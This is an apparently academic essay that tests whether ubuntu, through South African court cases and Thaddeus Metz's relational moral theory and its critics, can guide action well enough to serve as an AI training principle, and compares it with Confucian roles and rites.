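Across these cases, ubuntu had the most independent influence on dissents, minority views about remedies, and a trial judgment that an appeal court overturned on that point. When a majority relied on ubuntu, a constitutional right or a statute already supported the same result. In *The Citizen v McBride* (2011), for example, a newspaper had called a man a murderer after he received amnesty for a political killing. Mogoeng Mogoeng, in the minority, thought ubuntu and the spirit of the reconciliation process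 should count against the newspaper, but the majority held that the paper was entitled to use the word.

Himonga and colleagues, who want ubuntu to transform South African law, found in 2013 that the judgments gave little indication of whether or how it would change the outcome of a hard case. They think courts had so far used it in fairly uncontroversial ways. They offer one apparent exception, *Koyabe v Minister for Home Affairs*, where the court held that Kenyans whom officials had declared illegal foreigners were entitled to reasons for that decision. Himonga and colleagues wonder how the judges could have justified this without ubuntu. But the judges also said that the constitution entitled the applicants to reasons, so this looks like another case where ubuntu led to the same result as an existing right.

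The South African cases support the objection that ubuntu is redundant better than the objection that it is empty. McKaiser makes both complaints, since he also thinks that ubuntu contains nothing that Western communitarian thought doesn't. In the cases, ubuntu repeatedly pointed towards mercy, negotiation and apology, which an empty principle could not do, but other principles usually pointed the same way. If a principle used to train an assistant is empty, AI judges will split over it or fall back on a habit of their own. If it is merely redundant, they may agree very well, but the developer will get much the same assistant as before.

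### Did two courts use Ubuntu for opposite verdicts?

The *New Clicks* litigation looks like the kind of example premise 2 needs. Pharmacies challenged the health minister's regulations controlling the price of medicines. The High Court rejected the challenge by two votes to one, and in a later judgment refusing permission to appeal, it said that ubuntu requires medicine to be accessible to rich and poor alike. The Supreme Court of Appeal then unanimously found the regulations invalid, also citing ubuntu.

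The two courts applied ubuntu to different questions. The High Court used it to support the purpose of the regulations. The appeal judges used it to criticise the High Court, which had taken months to decide an urgent matter and had given no explanation. They said that ubuntu ought to govern how courts treat citizens and each other. Both courts could be right about ubuntu, because people may owe one another both affordable medicine and prompt courts, and the regulations may still have been invalid for other reasons.

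*New Clicks* shows that judges can attach ubuntu to many subjects, which is evidence of generality, but not that two competent judges can find equal support in it for opposite answers to the same question. Clearer conflicts appear when two of ubuntu's own values bear on the same decision. In *Van Vuren v Minister of Correctional Services* (2010), a man whose death sentence had become life imprisonment after *Makwanyane* wanted the authorities to consider him for parole. The Constitutional Court said that rehabilitating such a prisoner recognises his dignity, connected this with ubuntu, and ordered the authorities to consider him. It added that they had to balance rehabilitation against the community's interest in being safe from crime. A value that centres on community gives weight to both, but the court took nothing from ubuntu that a parole board could use to decide how much risk is too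 much.

### Precedent, dignity and the case for leaving Ubuntu open

One reply to the vagueness objection is that courts can supply the missing content over time. Ubuntu was new to the judges in 1995, and later judgments have been more specific. In eviction cases, courts came to expect mediation. In criminal cases, judges began to prefer sentences that would keep an offender in work and reconcile him with his victim. By 2011, the court in *Afri-Forum v Malema* could draw on earlier judgments to list twelve features of ubuntu. Several of these help in comparing options because they favour one approach over another, such as mediation over confrontation, restorative over retributive justice, and reconciliation over estrangement.

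An AI judge could apply some of these features. Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a neighbour who has insulted him in front of others. One draft answer is a letter threatening to sue, and another suggests a meeting and offers wording to ask for an apology. The features listed in *Malema* favour the second draft, and most raters would see that. At least for ordinary quarrels, premise 2 is false of ubuntu as the courts have developed it. The list also has weaker entries, such as that ubuntu "dictates good attitudes and shared concern", on which hardly any two drafts would clearly differ.

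The facts of *Malema* also show the limits of the list. A politician had repeatedly sung a song from the struggle against apartheid that contained the words "shoot the Boer", and the court had to decide whether this was hate speech against white Afrikaners. According to the list, ubuntu favours mutual tolerance, but the parties disagreed about who should tolerate whom. Either Afrikaners should put up with a song from other people's history of resistance, or the singers should give it up because farmers hear it as a threat. The court judged the words by how the target group would reasonably understand them, not by what the singer said he meant, and found against him. That test mostly decided the case, and a court could apply it to hate speech without any theory of ubuntu.

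Relying on precedent also makes an account of ubuntu less faithful to its origins. Himonga and colleagues note that the judges in *Makwanyane* referred to almost no African historical or philosophical writing on ubuntu, and infer that their statements were largely personal views. Kroeze argues that the concept changes once it becomes part of a system of individual rights. The courts' version of ubuntu therefore takes part of its content from the South African Bill of Rights. A drafter could take usable principles from these judgments and honestly call them South African constitutional ubuntu, but it would be less accurate to present them as what Nguni speakers have always meant by the word.

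AI training would also need some substitute for precedent, because a judge model given a one-sentence principle from a list has no record of how other judges have applied it. A developer could supply one in part by attaching decided examples to the principle, which is now possible in a long constitution.

Another common reply is that dignity, equality and freedom are vague too. Himonga and colleagues point out that people have debated these ideas for centuries, and see no reason why "humaneness" or "compassion" should be any emptier. The reply succeeds against anyone who applies a double standard by accepting dignity as a legal value but rejecting ubuntu only because it is hard to define. The majority in *Beadica* did not do this.

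But the comparison with dignity and equality helps defenders only so much. Both principles are written into the South African Bill of Rights, lawyers can draw on a large body of decisions about them from many countries, and courts have had longer to work out what they exclude. More importantly, dignity and equality are themselves too vague to use unaided. Even if a drafter shows that "choose the response that better expresses ubuntu" is no vaguer than "choose the response that better respects dignity", the drafter still has to find out whether raters agree on either of them.

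The comparison with dignity also revives the redundancy objection. Bennett, a South African law professor, replies that the Western idea of dignity treats the individual as a bearer of rights, while ubuntu treats the individual as part of a community. Kroeze had found no sign that the emphasis on community changed what the judges meant by dignity. One trial judge, in a dispute over the right to protest, explained ubuntu through the Golden Rule, using versions from Confucius and the Gospel of Matthew. If ubuntu, Confucius and Matthew all express the same idea, a developer could use any of them.

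Some defenders accept the overlap and think it is an advantage. Keep and Midgley, whom Himonga and colleagues quote, argue that South African law must reflect the values of the whole population to be legitimate, so it helps if African and Western sources support the same rules. Himonga and colleagues agree that ubuntu would be worth keeping even if it were technically redundant. The same argument applies to AI if Gabriel is right that people with very different beliefs should be able to endorse an assistant's principles. It is a reason to name ubuntu in an AI constitution, but not a reason to expect the assistant to behave differently.

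Mokgoro and Bennett reject the demand for precision altogether. Bennett thinks South Africa is still forming its common values, so a strict definition now would restrict ubuntu too early. Mokgoro thinks ubuntu's openness makes it a better tool for changing society. Himonga and colleagues look for a middle way between a technical definition and a concept so open that it means nothing, and say the scenario will determine which parts of ubuntu apply.

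The breakfast joke is aimed at this. If the scenario determines which parts apply, we should be able to tell from the scenario which ones do. If we can't, the judge decides and uses the word ubuntu to make the decision sound respectable. This openness is less of a problem in a constitutional court, which has to give reasons that others can criticise, than it would be in AI training, where a model produces a very large number of verdicts that nobody reads.

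### The "end of ubuntu" debate

In 2013 Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* that ubuntu had reached its end. Their main claim suggests an explanation for ubuntu's vagueness, though it was not about vagueness. Metz's *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014) quotes them as holding that the ethic depends on small, relatively undeveloped communities whose members know and rely on one another. In their view, industrialisation has mostly destroyed such communities, and without them ubuntu becomes an "appendage" to the wishes of the elite.

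In a village, shared practices would have filled in what the maxim leaves open. Metz describes *letsema*, in which people moved from farm to farm and brought in each other's harvests, and the *lekgotla*, where people or their elders talked until they agreed on what to do about a dispute. He also notes that adults generally looked after all the children. People living there would have known from these practices what community required of them. Most of the practices have not survived in modern cities, though the words for them have. If Matolino and Kwindingwi are right, ubuntu may once have guided action well but now guides it badly, and people with power can interpret it however suits them.

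They also complain that politicians use ubuntu in a story of return to an authentic African past, and that this closes off other ways of being African. Matthew Kruger raises a similar worry about a Constitutional Court judgment on renaming streets in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria. Kruger, a former clerk to the Chief Justice who wrote the judgment, thinks the decision was probably morally right. But in *When Judges Do Metaphysics* he objects to its finding that people "must embrace the African philosophy of ubuntu" to be truly South African. Officials can require people to profess a value even if it is too vague to decide a case.

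Metz replies that misuse does not show an ethic to be unsound. Social Darwinists used evolutionary theory to argue against helping the poor, and the theory is still true. This is a good answer to the charge that ubuntu serves bad purposes, but it is less effective against the charge that ubuntu is indeterminate, because if an idea is easy to misuse, that is some evidence that it rules out little. Biologists can check what the Social Darwinists said against the predictions of evolutionary theory. Ubuntu can resist misuse in the same way only if it is definite enough for someone to show that a politician has misapplied it.

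Metz then argues that people can live by ubuntu in a modern city, because it always included hospitality to strangers and so never depended only on intimate relationships. He also suggests modern versions of the village practices. A government could coordinate volunteers, builders and book donors to set up school libraries. It could design housing around a shared courtyard where a dozen or so households help to raise the children, perhaps with a rule that children finish their homework before playing outside. Legislators could seek consensus instead of voting by party.

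These proposals show that ubuntu can still inspire people. Metz also claims that ubuntu entails that the African National Congress, which then held a parliamentary majority, should do much more to bring about a government of national unity. He suggests the libraries and the courtyard more tentatively, as ideas that may deserve a trial. Another admirer of ubuntu could reject the courtyard because it would let disapproving neighbours watch the mothers, and could say that rejecting it was also a way of caring about people.

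Metz's discussion of bureaucracy bears more directly on guidance. A clerk in a welfare office might like one applicant and be willing to bend the rules for her. Metz understands ubuntu as a combination of sharing a way of life with others and caring about their quality of life. A clerk who follows impersonal rules keeps her distance from the applicant, so in one respect she shows less ubuntu. But the state has to serve large numbers of people efficiently, and it should not treat them according to how well they get along with its staff. Metz concludes that the clerk should follow the rules, because the loss in closeness allows a much greater gain in people's welfare.

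This verdict has reasons behind it and goes against what many people would expect from an ethic of personal relationships, so it is some evidence that ubuntu can guide action under a suitable interpretation. But when sharing and caring conflict, Metz's interpretation says people should do what it takes in the circumstances to "strike a decent balance between the two". The welfare office is an easy case because so many people benefit from impartial rules. In a harder case, such as whether a daughter should leave a village that depends on her for a job that would pay for her brothers' schooling, two people could accept Metz's account and strike the balance differently. Metz has tried to narrow that disagreement by defining the two relationships more exactly and saying how a person should respond to them.

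## Metz's attempt to state Ubuntu as one principle

Metz's 2007 article *Toward an African Moral Theory* sought one basic principle that accounts for what all right acts have in common. Ukpokolo (2017) republished a revised version in *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*. Western philosophers already had several such principles. Utilitarians hold that right acts are those that do the most for people's well-being, and Kantians that they are those that respect people's capacity to govern themselves. Metz thought that African ethics had no equally well-defended rival, because most writers either described the morals of one people or proposed principles that were too vague, too narrow or too Western.

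Metz argues that people who accept certain moral judgments common in sub-Saharan Africa have good reason to accept his principle, because it explains those judgments better than the other principles in the literature. He doesn't argue that the principle is true, or that any African people ever held it in his words. He also decided in advance that the theory should make no basic appeal to God or ancestors.

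### Twelve judgments to explain

Metz starts with twelve kinds of act that he thinks most admirers of ubuntu consider wrong. He believes Westerners are about as likely to consider the first six wrong, but less likely to object to the other six.

| Wrong for Africans and Westerners alike | Wrong more often for Africans |
|---|---|
| A. Killing innocent people for money | G. Making policy despite dissent instead of seeking consensus |
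| B. Having sex with someone without consent | H. Making retribution, not reconciliation, a central aim of criminal justice |
| C. Deceiving people, except in defence of oneself or others | I. Creating wealth mainly by competition instead of cooperation |
| D. Stealing things one doesn't need | J. Distributing wealth mainly by individual rights instead of need |
| E. Violating trust for a small personal gain | K. Ignoring others and flouting communal norms and rituals |
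| F. Giving out opportunities by race | L. Not marrying and having children |

Each act is *pro tanto* wrong, which means there is always a reason against it, but stronger reasons can justify it. For example, Metz thinks many Africans would say that Nelson Mandela was right to put politics before his family.

In the right-hand column, retribution means punishing someone because he deserves it, in proportion to what he did, whether or not any good comes of it. Metz contrasts this with South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with political crimes of the apartheid era. On sharing wealth, he quotes a saying that a person with two cows who can live on the milk of one should give away the milk of the other. To illustrate the duty to take part in communal life, he borrows Shutte's story about a convent where, after chores and prayers, the German nuns often kept working, by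 knitting or sewing, while the African nuns talked. The Germans thought the Africans lacked diligence, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people.

The evidence that these judgments are widespread isn't very strong. Metz calls them tendencies and takes them from philosophers, anthropologists and sayings, not from surveys, and a single convent is weak evidence about a whole continent. But his argument doesn't require the judgments to be universal, only that people who write about African ethics find them less controversial than the principles that might explain them.

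### Why five principles fail

Metz then tests six principles that he finds, or finds suggested, in writings on ubuntu.

**U1: Right acts respect human dignity.** Mokgoro wrote something like this in *Makwanyane*. If dignity comes from the capacity for free choice, as Kant thought, the principle gives no clear reason to prefer reconciliation to retribution, to uphold rituals or to have children. If dignity belongs instead to human life itself, the principle doesn't explain why lies and broken promises are wrong when they damage nobody's life. A defender could answer that lies weaken the community on which everyone's life depends. Metz accepts that this may be true of a small society that hunts and farms together. But an occasional lie in a modern society endangers nobody's life, and many Africans would still condemn it.

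**U2: Right acts promote the well-being of others.** Metz attributes this view to the Ghanaian philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye. Like any principle based only on welfare, it does not easily explain why theft or racial discrimination is wrong when it benefits people overall, especially if the victims never find out.

**U3: Right acts promote the well-being of others without violating anyone's rights.** Gyekye calls his version of this view moderate communitarianism. Metz objects that consensus, cooperation and tradition can be inefficient ways to raise welfare. He says that much social science favours majority voting, competitive markets and unconventional behaviour, so people who followed U3 would often have little reason to do what many Africans value. He gives no references for this. He also assumes that taking part in communal life isn't itself a large part of living well. Gyekye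 could reject that assumption, so U3 does better on this test than Metz suggests.

**U4: Right acts develop one's own humanity through positive relationships with others.** This is probably the most common reading of African ethics, and Metz attributes it to Shutte and the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose. Metz imagines someone who will die without a new kidney, which nobody will give him. A dead man can't develop his humanity, so U4 seems to allow him to kill an innocent person for the organ. Adding a ban on violating rights would solve that problem, but it would still be hard to explain under U4 why anyone should ever die for others, since dying ends one's development.

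Jason van Niekerk defended U4 in a symposium on the article, and Metz replied to him and three other critics in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*. Van Niekerk argued that a person who kills an innocent would damage his character too badly to develop further. Metz asked what would happen if the killer took a pill that made him forget. Van Niekerk also argued that a single terrible act, such as refusing to die for others, could ruin a life, which he compared to a story or song. Metz answered that a piece of chamber music with one bad part may still be worth hearing for the other three.

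Metz's last objection is better because it doesn't depend on odd cases. Under U4, the basic reason to help others is that helping makes the helper a better person. Van Niekerk replied that a good person's motive would still be concern for others. Metz answers that the ideal moral person would then hold a false belief, that other people are worth helping for their own sake. He concedes that U4 fits the maxim about persons well. Rejecting U4 gives him a more plausible account of why we should help people, but one somewhat less faithful to that maxim, the most quoted sentence in the tradition.

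**U5: Right acts show solidarity with groups whose survival is under threat.** This principle comes from Lovemore Mbigi and Jenny Maree's work on ubuntu and management. It is too narrow, since keeping a promise or joining in a ritual can be right even when it does nothing to fight poverty.

**U6: Right acts produce harmony and reduce discord.** Tutu wrote that for Africans, social harmony is the greatest good. Metz thinks U6 is the best of the six, but too vague until someone explains what harmony is.

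### What harmony consists of

Metz considers two possible meanings of harmony. The first is *shared identity*, in which you think of yourself as part of a "we", the others include you in it, you have goals in common, and you coordinate your activities to reach them. Its opposite is division, as between enemies on a battlefield. Shared identity can't be all that matters, because the members of the party that enforced apartheid had plenty of it.

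The second is *good-will*. A person with good-will wishes someone well, believes that they deserve help, aims and acts to help them for their sake, and feels glad when they benefit and sorry when they come to harm. The opposite is ill-will, such as sadism. To show that good-will can exist without shared identity, Metz imagines two strangers in separate rooms who cannot communicate. Each has a button that benefits the other, perhaps by bringing a tasty meal. Each learns what their own button does, but neither knows who is helping them, and both keep pressing. They care about each other without being a "we". Business firms usually have shared identity without good-will. Managers and workers may speak of "we", but few workers work for the sake of the managers.

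Metz thinks good-will matters more than shared identity, and that relationships with both are best. He compares the combination to friendship, or to love in a broad sense. In later work he calls good-will *solidarity*. His 2007 formula is that an act is right to the extent that it promotes shared identity based on good-will, and wrong to the extent that it fails to do so and tends to encourage division and ill-will.

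The formula explains most of the twelve judgments. Killers, rapists and cheats neither cooperate with their victims nor act for their good. A society that reaches consensus has a strong shared identity, and people who join in rituals build one. A business owner who competes only for profit isn't acting for other people's sake, even if customers gain. The formula is weakest at explaining judgment L, a duty to marry and procreate that falls heavily on women. Metz says that new children enlarge the "we", but a couple could also enlarge it by adopting a child or taking in a lonely relative.

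### From promoting friendship to respecting the capacity for it

The 2007 formula has the same problem as other principles that tell people to produce as much of something good as they can. Metz describes a doctor who could kill one fairly healthy patient and give her organs to three people who would otherwise die. The three survivors would probably have more friendships than she would, so a doctor who wanted to maximise friendship should kill her. Metz had noted in the original article that the theory needed restrictions. When the philosopher Allen Wood objected that it would require people to violate ubuntu for any small gain in harmony, Metz said he was "absolutely convinced" by the objection.

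Wood suggested that people should act harmoniously instead of maximising harmony. Metz first tried keeping harmony as a goal, with limits on how people may pursue it. By 2011 he preferred to say that people should *honour* communal relationships. Someone who honours them does what she can to be friendly and to foster friendliness in others, without using very unfriendly means. The doctor may not kill her patient, because killing an innocent person is about as unfriendly as an act can be.

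Metz adds that a person may treat someone in a substantially unfriendly way when this is necessary to prevent or correct comparable unfriendliness by the other person. Without this exception, it would be wrong to use force against a violent attacker. Kidnappers violate human rights because their victims have not been unfriendly. Officials may quarantine a man with an incurable, fatal and easily spread disease if he refuses to isolate himself.

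The 2011 article also contains a new account of human dignity, which Metz bases on the *capacity* to identify with others and show solidarity with them. If dignity depended on actual relationships, a prisoner in solitary confinement would have none for his jailers to violate. Everyone above a threshold has equal dignity, including those who have misused the capacity. A very few human beings, such as infants born without most of their brain, fall below the threshold, but he thinks they still have moral status, for instance because they can feel pain. *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values* (Metz, 2017) applies a similar idea to animals, giving greater moral status to those more capable in principle of relating communally with typical human beings.

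Metz then made this capacity the foundation of his whole theory. Metz (2014) holds that an act is wrong insofar as it degrades a person's special ability to enter into relationships of identity and solidarity. His 2022 book, *A Relational Moral Theory*, likewise holds that people must respect one another's capacity to befriend others and to be befriended. This protects a lonely person as fully as a popular one. It also brings Metz closer to Kant, since he now bases morality on something about each individual.

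### Where the principle needs judgment

The theory gives a definite answer in some disputes. In *S v Walters*, the Constitutional Court allowed police to use deadly force on a suspect they couldn't otherwise arrest if he threatened serious harm or if they reasonably suspected him of a crime involving serious bodily harm. Metz accepts the first ground and rejects the second. Shooting a man is extremely unfriendly, so it has to prevent a comparable harm, and someone who killed last year may threaten nobody today. Metz grants that bringing him to trial is a benefit, but thinks it is too small to justify deadly force.

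This is good evidence against the claim that people can cite ubuntu equally well for any verdict. Metz's ubuntu also conflicts with the judges' view here, rather than restating existing law. But his rule allows unfriendliness to correct past harm as well as to prevent future harm, and a victim's parents could say that a trial is the only thing anyone can still do for them. To answer them, Metz has to judge that a trial is worth less than a life. Most people would agree, but this doesn't follow from the definitions of identity and solidarity.

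The daughter who might take a job away from her village to pay for her brothers' schooling has a harder choice, because nobody in her case is hostile to anyone. Suppose also that her mother is ill and that the neighbours rely on her at harvest. She could apply the theory in four steps:

1. She lists the relationships at stake, which are those with her mother, her brothers and her neighbours.
2. She works out what each option does to identity and solidarity. If she leaves, she shares less of the village's life but helps her brothers. If she stays, she keeps that shared life and can nurse her mother.
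3. She asks whether either option involves very unfriendly means. Neither does, since she needn't deceive or subordinate anyone.
4. She asks which option is friendlier on the whole.

Her decision depends on the fourth step, which needs judgment. Metz's view that solidarity usually matters more than identity helps only a little, because nursing a sick mother is as clear a case of solidarity as paying school fees.

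The theory still rules out many actions. Her family must not lock her in, and she must not secretly leave with the harvest money. If she goes, she has reason to visit and call as well as send money, because money alone would be solidarity without much shared life. Two raters who understood Metz's definitions would probably agree on these points, and on much similar everyday advice, but still disagree about whether she should go.

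### Questions Metz leaves open

Metz ended the 2007 article with a list of unanswered questions, which he kept in the edition that Ukpokolo published:

- Does an act have to produce harmony in order to be right, or is it enough that the person reasonably expected it to?
- Must the person be part of the harmony? Someone may have to choose between a friendly relationship of her own and a greater amount of friendliness among other people.
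- When may someone promote wider harmony at the expense of local harmony? Most writers on African ethics think charity begins at home, but "home" could mean one's lineage, one's family, one's existing relationships or the people who live nearby.
- Can anyone share an identity with human beings in general?
- May someone cause a little discord now for more harmony later, and are there wrong ways to promote harmony that involve no discord at all?

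Metz's later work answers some of these questions. His ban on very unfriendly means settles most cases in which someone would cause discord now to bring about harmony later. The ban leaves open how much mild unfriendliness is acceptable, as when a friend says something hurtful to end a family quarrel. In 2011 he defined solidarity partly as acting in ways reasonably expected to help, which suggests that an act's expected effects matter more than its actual results.

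It is still unclear whether the agent must be part of the harmony, because "be as friendly as one can" and "foster friendliness in others" can conflict, and Metz doesn't rank them. This matters for an AI assistant, which often advises on relationships it isn't part of. Equal dignity protects strangers from very unfriendly treatment, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between local and wider harmony, such as how much to give a stranger when a cousin also needs help.

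### Objections to the method

Ramose, who grounds his own account of ubuntu partly on the word's etymology, called Metz's theory "a cadaverous caricature of ubuntu". He thought that in looking for one basic principle, Metz was looking for something eternal and unchangeable, and that a theory reached by strictly analytic methods had no claim to be African. Metz replies that he wants only to capture recurring tendencies. He defends his method by comparing himself to a scientist who uses Western science to show that a South African plant has healing powers, since we would still call the plant a South African treatment.

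The comparison is only partly fair. The plant would heal people whether or not anyone tested it, but Metz's method helps determine what his theory contains. He chose to look for a single principle that had no religious foundation and differed from the dominant Western theories. In his reply to Ramose, he admits that he should have discussed Wiredu's account of the Akan people of Ghana, which says their first principle of morals is "sympathetic impartiality", the idea behind the golden rule. He then says that the golden rule was never a contender, because he wanted a principle that differed from the dominant Western ones. If the Akan do live by the golden rule, his search was bound to miss their first principle.

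In *Humanness and Harmony*, Lucy Allais (2022) also questions in what sense Metz's theory is African. She distinguishes his explanation of what ubuntu is from his moral theory, which has ubuntu as its basic value. Metz's own test is fairly easy to pass. A theory counts as African if beliefs common in sub-Saharan Africa, particularly those more common there than in the West, inform and support it, and it need not be unique to Africa. This is a reasonable definition for a reconstruction, but a developer who told users in Durban that an assistant follows "African values" would give most of them a different impression.

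Futter's *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu* also argues that Metz has misunderstood what kind of concept ubuntu is. It compares ubuntu with *sōphrosynē*, an ancient Greek ideal that combined moderation, modesty and self-knowledge. A visitor to Sparta who collected the Spartans' moral judgments would learn that young people should honour their parents and that nobody should betray a friend. He would be wrong to conclude that *sōphrosynē* explains both, because the Spartans treated betrayal as a matter of justice. In the same way, ubuntu may be one virtue among several, with kindness and forgiveness at its centre. Futter notes that writers on African ethics hardly mention courage, although the Zulu were famous for valuing it in war. He also thinks that turning a virtue into a rule about right acts leaves something out, because a virtue often lies in how something is done.

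Metz can answer part of this. He sets character aside and aims only to reconstruct a principle of right action, so it doesn't matter to him whether Zulu speakers would call every wrong act a failure of ubuntu. Futter's point about manner is harder to answer, since two people can give the same gift, one warmly and one with contempt. Metz's definition of good-will does include motives and feelings, but a rater who sees only a written answer will find those hard to judge.

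Douglas Farland, another critic in the symposium, challenged the twelve judgments themselves. He noted that many people accept racial preferences that compensate for past discrimination, and Metz narrowed judgment F to exclude such preferences. Farland also noted that the Zulu sometimes executed murderers, so that the killer might "follow the man he has killed". Metz replied that this doesn't show a retributive motive, because people may have wanted to appease ancestors or deter other killers. That is possible, but the quoted words fit repayment at least as well. Still, Metz claims only that retribution isn't the dominant aim in African moral thinking, and a single practice can't refute that.

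Farland also argues that if the only basic duty is to promote harmony, the twelve judgments add nothing once we know what promotes it. On this view, a childless couple who promote harmony better without children have done nothing wrong at all, whereas a *pro tanto* wrong would leave something to regret. Metz suggests that each failure of harmony can still count against an act that is right on balance, much as a consequentialist can regret the one death in a choice that saves five, but he says he isn't sure this works.

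### Rights, metaphysics and the contrast with the West

Metz wants the theory to support individual rights as well as community, and Oyowe (2013) thinks it cannot do both. Oyowe imagines a gay man in a community that abhors homosexuality as a threat to its harmony. If the man's freedom comes first, the theory is liberal, with some communal language added. If harmony comes first, his rights aren't secure. If the two count equally, the theory supports opposite verdicts, and anyone who decides case by case needs a higher principle to explain why freedom wins in one case and loses in another. Allais likewise questions the attempt to ground human rights on the single value of ubuntu.

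Metz replies that he has only one basic value, the capacity for communal relationships. Respecting it already includes leaving people free, because friends cooperate and do not dominate one another. Imprisoning the gay man for decades would stunt his capacity for friendship and would be extremely unfriendly to someone who has not been unfriendly himself.

This counts against prison. The neighbours could answer that the man was unfriendly first, by dividing the community, but Metz holds that communal relationships are an objectively desirable way of interacting that should guide a community's norms, so the neighbours' feelings don't decide who was unfriendly. Judgment K, that flouting communal norms is somewhat wrong, is still a difficulty, because a reader who takes it seriously could conclude that the man ought to conform even though nobody may punish him. Metz says African values don't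 forbid nonconformity, though they give some weight to whether behaviour upsets communal norms. He doesn't say how much weight, so Oyowe's demand for a further principle is fair in this case.

Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects to the theory's foundations. Metz holds that no moral conclusions follow from premises about what exists, yet he derives people's moral status from properties that are supposed to give them value, which Flikschuh regards as moral metaphysics. She asks whether he rejects all metaphysical foundations or only African ones. Her question has some force, because in his 2011 article he sets aside the traditional idea that every human being has a God-given life force, partly on the grounds that it is a contested form of supernaturalism. Metz could reply that people of any religion can observe the capacity for friendship but not a life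 force, which is a good reason to prefer the capacity in a diverse society. But observation shows only that people have the capacity. To conclude that having it gives them dignity, Metz needs the kind of premise he claims to do without.

It is also unclear how far "relational" and "individual" mark a real difference between African and Western ethics. Metz says that Western theories usually base morality on something internal to a person, such as autonomy or the ability to feel pleasure, while his own refers essentially to other people. But a capacity for friendship belongs to an individual as much as autonomy does, and Kant's demand that we never treat people merely as means is a demand about how to relate to them. As Oyowe points out, Metz also says that friendship is valuable partly because people enter it "of their own accord", so autonomy is part of what he values. Kantians and followers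 of Metz will therefore agree about slavery and torture. They are more likely to disagree about sharing, reconciliation and politics. For example, Metz thinks a constitutional amendment to replace party politics with the consensus he favours is worth debating.

### Is Metz more precise than his rivals?

Other philosophers have stated the core of African ethics in a sentence or two, and one can ask what each statement would mean for the daughter with the job offer.

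| Philosopher | What makes an act right | What the daughter would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wiredu | Sympathetic impartiality, with human well-being as the goal | Whose place to imagine herself in, when her mother and her brothers want different things |
| Gyekye | It promotes others' well-being without violating rights | Which option does more good, and whether anyone has a right to her presence |
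| Shutte | It makes her more fully human by taking her deeper into community | Which life does this |
| Ramose | It affirms her humanity by recognising the humanity of others and forming humane relations with them | Nearly everything, since both options can be humane |
| Metz | It respects people's capacity for identity and solidarity | Which option is friendlier on the whole |

Gyekye's principle is probably the most determinate for this choice. It implies that she should go if her wages would do more good than her presence and nobody has a right to keep her. People could investigate much of this question, such as what the schooling would be worth and who else could nurse her mother. But the principle is only as definite as Gyekye's list of rights, and people who accept the principle can disagree about the list.

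Metz is more specific about how people treat each other. He divides friendliness into parts that a reader can look for in a letter or a plan, such as whether the writer cooperates or gives orders, and whether he tries to help or to hurt. Wiredu's golden rule depends on what each person wants. Metz gives the example of a business owner who believes in tough competition and would accept being driven out of business himself. The golden rule would allow this owner to ruin his rivals, which Wiredu would probably not approve of. Shutte and Ramose stay closest to the maxim about persons and give the least help with particular decisions.

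None of the five principles, as stated, gives the daughter a duty as a daughter. With such a duty, she could know whether her mother comes before her brothers without working out which choice is friendlier or does more good.

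## How Confucian ethics guides action through roles, rites and judgment

Confucian ethics gives the daughter a duty as a daughter. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that children should not travel far while their parents are alive, and that those who do travel should have a fixed destination. So she should be slow to leave, and if she goes, her mother should know where she is. Mencius calls serving one's parents the greatest service in *Li Lou I*, a chapter of the *Mencius* (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project). That puts her mother ahead of the neighbours, and probably ahead of the school fees.

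Mencius also tells a story about serving a parent. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, always gave his father wine and meat. When clearing the dishes he asked who should have the leftovers, and if his father asked whether there were any, he said yes. Zengzi's own son later gave him wine and meat but never asked who should have the leftovers, and if Zengzi asked whether there were any, he said no so that he could serve them again. Mencius says that the son nourished only the mouth and body, while Zengzi nourished his father's will. If the sick mother wants her daughter to take the job, a daughter who insists on staying may be making the son's mistake.

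### General terms and exact rites

At its most general, Confucian ethics is as open to the vagueness objection as Ubuntu. Confucius told one disciple that *ren* was to love people and another that it was to overcome oneself and return to ritual. Connolly, in *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics*, notes that *ren* appears over a hundred times in the *Analects* and lists seventeen other qualities that Confucius recommends, from trustworthiness and courage to reticence. With *ren*, that makes eighteen, the same number of values Kroeze counted when she called ubuntu bloated. Eno (2015), in *Analects of Confucius*, a translation with commentary, says that many of the most engaging passages have always had competing interpretations, starting with the first one in the book. Telling an AI judge to choose the response that shows more *ren* would help it about as much as telling it to choose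 the one that shows more ubuntu.

The rites are much more exact. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three functions of *li*: delimiting, supportive and ennobling. A wedding rite can do all three. It distinguishes marriage from elopement, gives the couple an approved way to satisfy their wish to marry, and trains the groom in reverence when he hands the bride the carriage strap. A rule-writer can easily write the first function as a principle, but the third is harder, because a groom can hand over the strap resentfully. *Yi* applies to situations that the rites don't cover.

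Rites and roles together can settle a particular request. When Yan Hui, Confucius's best student, died, Yan Hui's father asked for Confucius's carriage to sell so he could buy an outer coffin. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Xian Jin*, the eleventh book of the *Analects* in Legge's translation, Confucius refused because he had buried his own son without an outer coffin, and because it was not proper for a man who had held his rank to go on foot. Anyone who knew the customs could check both reasons. But a rule about carriages could not settle how much he should weep for Yan Hui. When his students called his weeping excessive, he asked for whom he should mourn bitterly if not for this man.

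Rules about carriages rarely apply to conversations with an assistant, so a drafter needs the purposes behind them. Confucius sometimes gives these. Ritual prescribed a linen cap, but people had begun to wear silk ones, and he accepted the change because silk was more economical. Ritual also had people bow below the hall before going up. When they began bowing only at the top, he thought it arrogant and kept to the older way, although he was in the minority. He evidently believed that a rite could change as long as the change didn't undermine its purpose. Fuller recommended the same sort of reasoning from purpose for the truck in the park.

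### One question with two answers

In *Analects* 11.22, Confucius fits his advice to each student's temperament, though his opposite answers can at first seem to show that his teaching supports any verdict. Zi Lu asks whether he should immediately put into practice what he hears, and Confucius says no, because his father and elder brothers are there for him to consult. Ran You asks the same question, and Confucius tells him to act immediately. When a third student, Gongxi Hua, says the two answers perplex him, Confucius explains that Ran You is retiring and slow, so he urged him forward, while Zi Lu has more than his share of energy, so he held him back.

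Confucius gave the two students opposite answers, and each answer would have been bad advice for the other student. The right answer depends on who is asking, much as the right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight. Confucius also had a standard to aim at, since he says elsewhere in the Analects that going too far is as wrong as falling short.

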